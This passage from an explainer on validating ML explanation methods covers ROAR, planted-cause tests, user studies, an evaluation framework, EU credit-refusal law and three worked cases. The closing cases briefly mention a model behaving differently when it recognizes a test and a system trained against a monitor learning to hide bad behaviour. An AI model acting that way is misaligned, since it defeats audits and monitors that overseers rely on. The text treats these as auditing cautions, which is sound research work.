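### Remedies for the trap

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the pixels ranked most important from every training and test image and trains new networks on the altered images. The better the ranking, the lower the new networks' accuracy. In this test, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings, and often worse. Averaging the squares of the gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image did far better.

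ROAR takes a lot of compute, and it tests new networks that may rely on different pixels than the original network does. It can also miss a feature that mattered if another feature carries the same information.

ROAR is also biased towards compact shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the area of bird photographs at random. Retrained accuracy was 62% when they removed scattered pixels and 5% when they removed a single rectangle, although neither choice used any information about the model. They then blurred the maps from several explanation methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This bias may partly explain why the squared gradients did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to remove whole objects. A fair random baseline should remove compact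 blocks as well as scattered pixels.

Another remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's response to inputs unlike its training data depends heavily on its random starting weights, which nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They added a copy of every training text with the same label but 50% to 95% of the words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Unlike ROAR, this method lets a user test single explanations of the model she will actually use, but she has to plan for it before training.

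For a model already in service, the developer can replace the removed parts with realistic ones. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite the important words so that the text still resembles normal input. Replacing the words in other ways significantly changed the ranking of explanation methods, so a removal score means little unless its author states how the parts were replaced. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes ROAD, a successor to ROAR that fills in missing pixels without retraining. The bias towards compact shapes remains, since blurring improved 78 of 81 ROAD scores.

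A test that deletes the important regions is worth pairing with one that adds them back. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that the two tests ranked methods differently, and that adding regions back tended to favour broader maps.

### Planting a known cause

The developer can test an explanation method by planting a cause in the data, so that she knows what the explanation should show. She adds two meaningless codes to a copy of the bank's records and changes the outcomes so that only the first code strongly affects default. She trains a test model on this copy, then changes each code in some applications to confirm that the model uses the first and ignores the second. A good method should rank the first code near the top and give the second almost no importance.

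*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses pictures with several objects in this way. The researchers trained one network to name the shape in a picture and another to name the digit, and the saliency maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

Planted causes are usually simpler and stronger than real faults, so a method that misses a planted cause is unlikely to find subtler faults. Even if the method finds the planted cause, it may still fail on the real scorer.

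### Whether explanations help people

Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as how much more often people correctly predict the model's output with the explanation than without it. Suppose people predict the scorer's decisions correctly 78% of the time with explanations and 70% without. With 100 predictions in each group, this eight-point difference could easily be due to chance. The developer would need about 470 independent predictions per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

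Most studies instead measure whether people make better decisions, which they can do even if the explanation is unfaithful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual logic puzzles, answering first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose after they saw the AI's answer but did not rise further with the explanation, while confidence rose only with the explanation. The study was small, and people who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change their minds.

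*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested different explanations of an AI's predictions on separate groups of people. In the group that saw only the prediction, 24 of 80 people were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people given neutral explanations and lower among those given explanations written to persuade, although this analysis was exploratory.

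Experts can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged tutors' praise of students with help from GPT-4. They did better than people without the AI but worse than the AI alone, partly because experienced tutors often overruled it when it was right. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

A study should therefore include a group that sees no explanations, and some cases where the AI's advice is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions, and explanations lead people to follow its advice 90% of the time instead of 80%, whether or not it is right. Their accuracy rises from 68% to 74%, but they catch only 10% of its errors instead of 20%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates these effects in a fact-checking experiment that varies the type of explanation, whether the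 AI is right, and how certain it is.

### The 2026 evaluation framework

Barez and colleagues combine such tests into a framework with five dimensions. They wrote it for methods that study a model's internals, so its "components" are neurons, features or circuits. Most of its questions also apply to other kinds of explanation.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
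| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a clear effect |
| Stability | Does the result survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Overlap between the features found with different seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance without them, and with them alone |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the result? | Improvement in predicting or repairing the model |

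Testing faithfulness and causal validity requires intervening on the model, for example by activation patching, so these criteria can support causal claims. Completeness can support a causal claim only if the researcher measures it by intervening. If a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations well, for example, that supports only a descriptive claim. Stability and human interpretability cannot establish a cause, because an explanation can be stable and easy to understand but still false.

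For a set of components $S$ and a measure of performance $M$, the survey defines

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{whole model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(S \text{ alone})}{M(\text{whole model})}.$$

Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, 54% after a researcher disables $S$, and 72% when only $S$ works normally. Necessity is then 0.40 and sufficiency 0.80. Because guessing gets 50% of the questions right, necessity would be only 0.44 even if disabling $S$ made the model fail completely, so 0.40 is close to the maximum. Guessing would also give a sufficiency of 0.56 if $S$ contributed nothing. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those for random components of the same size, which reveals the effect of guessing.

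Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and several others. If disabling $S$ changes the target by 0.36 and two unrelated behaviours by 0.02 each, specificity is 0.90. Without this measure, a component that all the model's behaviours depend on could be mistaken for the explanation of one.

The survey acknowledges that nobody has a principled threshold for a good score on these measures, and that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies. It recommends that researchers report unfavourable results along with good ones and name the inputs on which their explanation fails.

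## Choosing and combining methods, with three worked cases

A method can pass every validation check and still not provide the information someone needs. For example, SHAP can correctly divide a refused applicant's score among the forty facts about her without identifying what she should change. This table compares thirteen methods by what each one uses.

| Method | Access | New labelled data | Hypothesis needed | Joint or post-hoc | One-time or continuous | Main benefit | Main downside |
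|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Queries | None | Yes | Post-hoc | One-time, repeated after updates | Shows cause and effect on realistic inputs | Finds only what someone thought to test |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Queries | None | No | Post-hoc | Either, but many queries per decision | Ranks the inputs of any model | Does not show what changing an input would do |
| Counterfactual search | Queries | None | No | Post-hoc | Either | Anyone can verify it with one query | Gives one of many possible answers |
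| Integrated gradients | Gradients | None | No | Post-hoc | Either | Scores all inputs at once | Depends on the baseline |
| Activation patching | Activations, to read and change | None, but matched pairs of inputs | Yes, a contrast to study | Post-hoc | One-time | Shows which computations affect the output | Can miss redundant activations |
| Influence functions | Gradients and training data | None | No | Post-hoc | One-time | Points to training examples | Rough estimates for large networks |
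| Model diffing | Two versions of a model | None | No | Post-hoc | One-time, after an update | Ignores what the versions share | Needs a clean earlier version |
| Linear probe | Activations, to read | Yes | Yes | Post-hoc | Either | Very little computing per input | May detect information the model ignores |
| Steering or erasure | Activations, to change | Yes, to find the direction | Yes | Post-hoc | One-time as a test | Tests whether a concept affects the output | May disturb other concepts |
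| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, to read | None to train, some to check names | No | Post-hoc | Mostly one-time | Suggests unexpected concepts | Misses rare features, gives false leads |
| Rule list or additive model | Control of training | None beyond past outcomes | No | Joint | Continuous | The calculation is the explanation | Needs meaningful inputs, may be less accurate |
| Concept bottleneck model | Control of training | Yes, for every concept | Yes, a list of concepts | Joint | Continuous | Users can correct a concept | Concepts can carry hidden information |
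| Chain of thought | The model's written reasoning | None | No | Joint | Either | Anyone can read it | Can leave out the real cause |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has a similar table of seven techniques. All seven use a model's internals, so the table has no column for model access. It also leaves out models designed to be readable, because Google DeepMind expected them to perform significantly worse at the scale of leading models.

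In both tables, probes and steering vectors need labels, while sparse autoencoders and influence functions do not. Google DeepMind's table lists the supervision for activation patching as "Complicated". Activation patching needs no labels, but the investigator has to choose which pairs of inputs to compare, and that choice expresses a hypothesis. Using separate columns for labels and hypotheses avoids this complication.

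Google DeepMind rates probing as needing few resources and sparse autoencoders as needing many because it is rating their use on very large models. A bank with a small model and no labels may find that probing needs more. At two minutes each, 4,000 labels would take a loan officer 133 hours, while training a sparse autoencoder for a small language model takes one processor about half a day.

Google DeepMind also rates the confidence that each technique gives. It rates patching and circuit analysis "medium" and everything else "low". It rates steering vectors low even though they intervene on the model, because it judges them as a way to control behaviour, and nobody can be sure they will work on new prompts. That uncertainty matters less to a developer who uses one to test a hypothesis on a fixed set of inputs. Google DeepMind's table lists automated interpretation, in which a language model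 names features, as a separate technique. Automated interpretation has no row here because it describes what another method has found.

### Six questions in order

An investigator can narrow down the table by answering six questions.

1. What does the explanation have to show? To claim that one thing caused another, she needs a method that changes something, such as a paired test or patching. To find a fault that nobody has named, she needs an open search, followed by a test of what it finds.
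2. Who will use it? An applicant needs reasons she can understand and challenge. A developer can work with a list of leads, most of them wrong.
3. What access does she have? Queries alone rule out seven of the ten post-hoc methods, unless the service also provides the output scores that some kinds of model diffing use.
4. Which labels exist, and which can she afford? Editing one detail in an input produces a labelled pair without a search for matching examples.
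5. Can she still choose the model? If so, she can compare readable models with opaque ones before anyone depends on the result.
6. How long does the explanation have to hold? A report on one version needs a date and a version number. A monitor needs a budget for alerts and for new tests after every update.

Model access comes third, even though it rules out the most methods, because an investigator who starts with her tools will tend to ask questions she can answer with them. She may then never request the access she needs.

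### The legal duty to explain a refusal

For a European bank, the law partly settles the first two questions. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked what this means in practice.

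In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that whoever is responsible for the data must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data they used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that a detailed description of every step is not enough either, and that the information must relate to her own case.

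The word "actually" matters because, if Dun & Bradstreet told the customer one result but used another, it must explain the one it used, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. By the same reasoning, a bank takes a risk if it explains refusals with an imitation of its scorer, because the two will sometimes disagree. This is an inference, since the ruling does not require a particular explanation method.

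A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must still give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A bank that buys scores from a vendor should therefore make sure its contract covers requests for this information.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, people have a separate right to ask whoever uses certain high-risk AI systems for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, which seems to include decisions by a loan officer who relies on a score.

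It is unclear whether Article 86 already binds the bank. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III of the Act. For credit assessment, these duties now begin on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The right to explanation is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, lists no exception for Chapter IX, so Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which were also postponed, and it is unclear from the timetable how the right can apply before those rules do.

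The bank's current scorer may be exempt from Article 86 even after December 2027. The Omnibus exempts private operators of high-risk systems already in service by then, unless the design later changes significantly. AlgoSoc also argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect alongside the GDPR right. So the bank can design its letters around the GDPR and add a sentence on the score's role, in case Article 86 applies too.

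### A bank chooses how to explain refusals

Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 applications a year and has 100,000 past loans to train on. It compares an additive model with its current neural network, explained by SHAP values and a counterfactual search. It has set aside €350,000 for the next three years and assumes these costs:

| Cost | Additive model | Neural network with explanations |
|---|---|---|
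| Building and testing | €120,000 | €80,000 |
| Checking explanations, per year | €10,000 | €50,000 |
| Extra loan losses from lower accuracy, per year | €60,000 | €0 |
| Total over three years | €330,000 | €230,000 |

The additive model costs €100,000 more, or about €3.30 per refusal. The bank chooses it because the letter can then describe the calculation that produced the decision.

For example, the bank might refuse any application that scores more than 5 points. An applicant gets 3.0 points for her debt of €12,000, 2.1 for her income and 0.8 for her short time in her job, and loses 0.4 for her repayment history, which gives a total of 5.5. The debt curve gives 2.2 points at €9,000, which would lower her total to 4.7. In its letter, the bank can therefore list the four facts in order of importance and tell her that it would have approved the loan with a debt of €9,000. If the model also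 has a term that combines debt with another input, the bank has to include the change in that term when it calculates the new total.

With the neural network, the counterfactual search, but not SHAP, could supply the sentence about a lower debt. A letter that combined the two might well satisfy the Court, but the bank would have to defend its choice of comparison group and how it fills in missing values. If the additive model caused losses of €500,000 a year, it would cost about €47 more per refusal, and the bank would do better to keep the network and base its letters mainly on counterfactuals.

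The bank rejects LIME because identical applications could get different reasons on different runs. A concept bottleneck model would need many new labels and add little, since the inputs are already named facts. A language model could write fluent letters, but if it chose the reasons itself, they might not be the ones that raised the score.

The additive model doesn't show whether its reasons are fair. The bank can see from it that a postcode added 0.6 points, but not whether the postcode stands in for ethnicity. To check this, the bank needs data on ethnicity, which is restricted. EU law now lets companies that provide or use AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. If the bank also applied rules outside the model, such as a minimum income, the letters have to mention them because they are part of the procedure it actually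 applied.

### An auditor tests a closed language model

Many people ask a commercial language model for financial advice, and a consumer organization suspects that the model favours one lender. The model's published documents mention no such preference. The organization hires an auditor for six weeks and gives her €1,000 for queries, which cost two cents each. She can chat with the model but has no access to its weights, output scores or system prompt.

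She spends the first week exploring. An auxiliary language model writes thousands of varied questions about loans, and a program counts which lenders the model recommends. Similar automation worked well in AuditBench. The counts suggest a bias toward a lender called Northbank, but Northbank may simply have better offers.

The auditor therefore writes scenarios with two loan offers and submits each scenario twice, swapping only the lenders' names. A model that ignores the names will recommend the same offer both times. In half the scenarios, Northbank's name comes first in the first version, so the auditor can tell a preference for Northbank from a preference for whichever offer comes first.

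She calculates in advance how many pairs she needs. If the swap changes the recommendation in a share $d$ of pairs, and the difference between the shares that favour each lender is $\delta$, then

$$n \approx \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. With $d = 0.09$, a preference of three percentage points takes about 780 pairs, and one of a single point takes about 7,050. Even the larger number costs only €282 in queries.

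Good scenarios are harder to get than queries. If she produces 7,050 pairs by changing the loan amounts in 50 templates, the pairs are not independent, and the formula overstates how much evidence they provide. She decides on 1,500 pairs based on real questions from the organization's members and analyses them with the same paired test as for the loan scorer. She also submits some prompts twice unchanged to measure random variation, and repeats a fixed set every day in case the vendor updates the model during the audit.

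She rejects LIME and SHAP, which are poorly suited to generated text. She could run probes or a sparse autoencoder on an open model, but that would show only how the open model works. She asks the original model why it recommended Northbank, since this takes almost no effort, but she uses its answers only as a source of ideas.

If the test finds a preference, she can report that Northbank's name changes the recommendations, but not why. The model may have learned the preference from favourable reviews on the web, the vendor may have trained it in, or the system prompt may contain it. To find out, she needs documents or deeper access, which a regulator may be able to get. Under rules the European Union adopted in 2026, its AI Office can order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises and to explain them, and can appoint outside auditors.

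If the test finds no preference across 1,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. The auditor can then rule out a large average preference on questions like these, but not one that appears only for a particular town or in another language. The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Google DeepMind gives its red teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may put in much more effort. The auditor lacks these advantages, so her failure to find a bias is weaker evidence that none exists.

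### A developer investigates an unexplained failure

A developer has fine-tuned an open-weight language model to read 3,000 loan letters a day and recommend approval or refusal. During a two-week trial, loan officers check every recommendation. In just under 1% of cases, about 400 in total, the model recommends approving a loan that the applicant cannot afford, and the developer does not know why. She has eight weeks, €5,000 for computing and 100 hours of loan officers' time.

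She sets aside half of the wrong approvals, and an equal number of sound recommendations, for a later test. She then reads 50 of the remaining wrong approvals and asks another language model how they differ from sound recommendations. This takes little time, but it suggests only that the wrong approvals involve longer letters, and shortening the letters does not correct the errors.

So she trains a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are more common in the failures. One is active in 20% of the wrong approvals but only 5% of the sound recommendations, and the difference also appears in the data she set aside. In the letters that activate it most, applicants mention that another lender has already approved them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes low-confidence techniques as good enough for this stage, because their purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

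The developer writes down her hypothesis that mentioning an earlier approval makes the model recommend loans that applicants cannot afford. She decides to abandon it if adding a sentence that mentions an earlier approval raises the rate of wrong approvals by less than five percentage points.

Loan officers take 600 letters from applicants who could not afford their loans and add a sentence about an earlier approval to each. The model's wrong approvals rise from 4% to 19%. Adding an equally long sentence about something irrelevant leaves the rate at 4%. This confirms the hypothesis about the model's behaviour, and the test only required querying the model. The officers also label 2,000 real letters by whether they mention an earlier approval. At five minutes per edited letter and one per label, the work takes 83 hours.

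She uses the labels to fit a probe, then removes its direction from the activations while the model processes the altered letters. Wrong approvals fall from 19% to 8%, while removing a random direction lowers them only to 18%. Recommendations for affordable loans hardly change. The probe therefore detects something that contributes to the failure, although the remaining gap between 8% and 4% suggests that some of the effect does not depend on that direction.

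The developer could now trace that route with circuit analysis, but she looks for the cause in the training data instead. Google DeepMind considers training-data attribution especially useful after fine-tuning, because the dataset is small enough to edit and retrain on. She already knows what to look for, so an ordinary text search is enough. She finds that the bank had approved nearly everyone who mentioned an earlier approval, because most of them were in good financial health. The pattern was real but misleading, as it was for asthma in the pneumonia data.

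She adds 300 of the altered letters to the training data, labelled as refusals, and keeps the other 300 for testing. She does not train the model to lower the probe's score. Google DeepMind warns that using a monitor as a training signal could lead a system to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. After retraining, the error rate on the test letters is 6%.

She still has to decide whether to run the probe on every letter. She assumes that 5% of letters mention an earlier approval and that 20% of applicants cannot afford their loan, whether or not their letter mentions an earlier approval. The probe detects 95% of the mentions and wrongly flags 1% of other letters. After retraining the model, she refits the probe and gets the same error rates.

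| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Letters flagged per day | 171 | 171 |
| Wrong approvals among them | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Share of flagged letters that are wrong approvals | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Share of all letters that are wrong approvals | 0.95% | 0.8% |

At four minutes per letter, the officers need more than 11 hours a day to check the flagged letters. Before retraining, checking flagged letters finds over three times as many errors as checking the same number of random letters. After retraining, it finds only slightly more, and a random sample can also reveal new kinds of failure. The developer therefore runs the monitor only until the retrained model goes into service. After that, officers check a random sample, and she runs the 300 test letters through every new version.

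Most of the original problem is still unexplained. Earlier approvals caused about 4.5 of the 28.5 wrong approvals a day, or 16%, even though the hypothesis passed every test. The developer should repeat the search on the wrong approvals that don't mention an earlier approval, but the autoencoder may have no feature for their cause. Her sample also contained no wrong refusals, so she has learned nothing about applicants the model wrongly refused.
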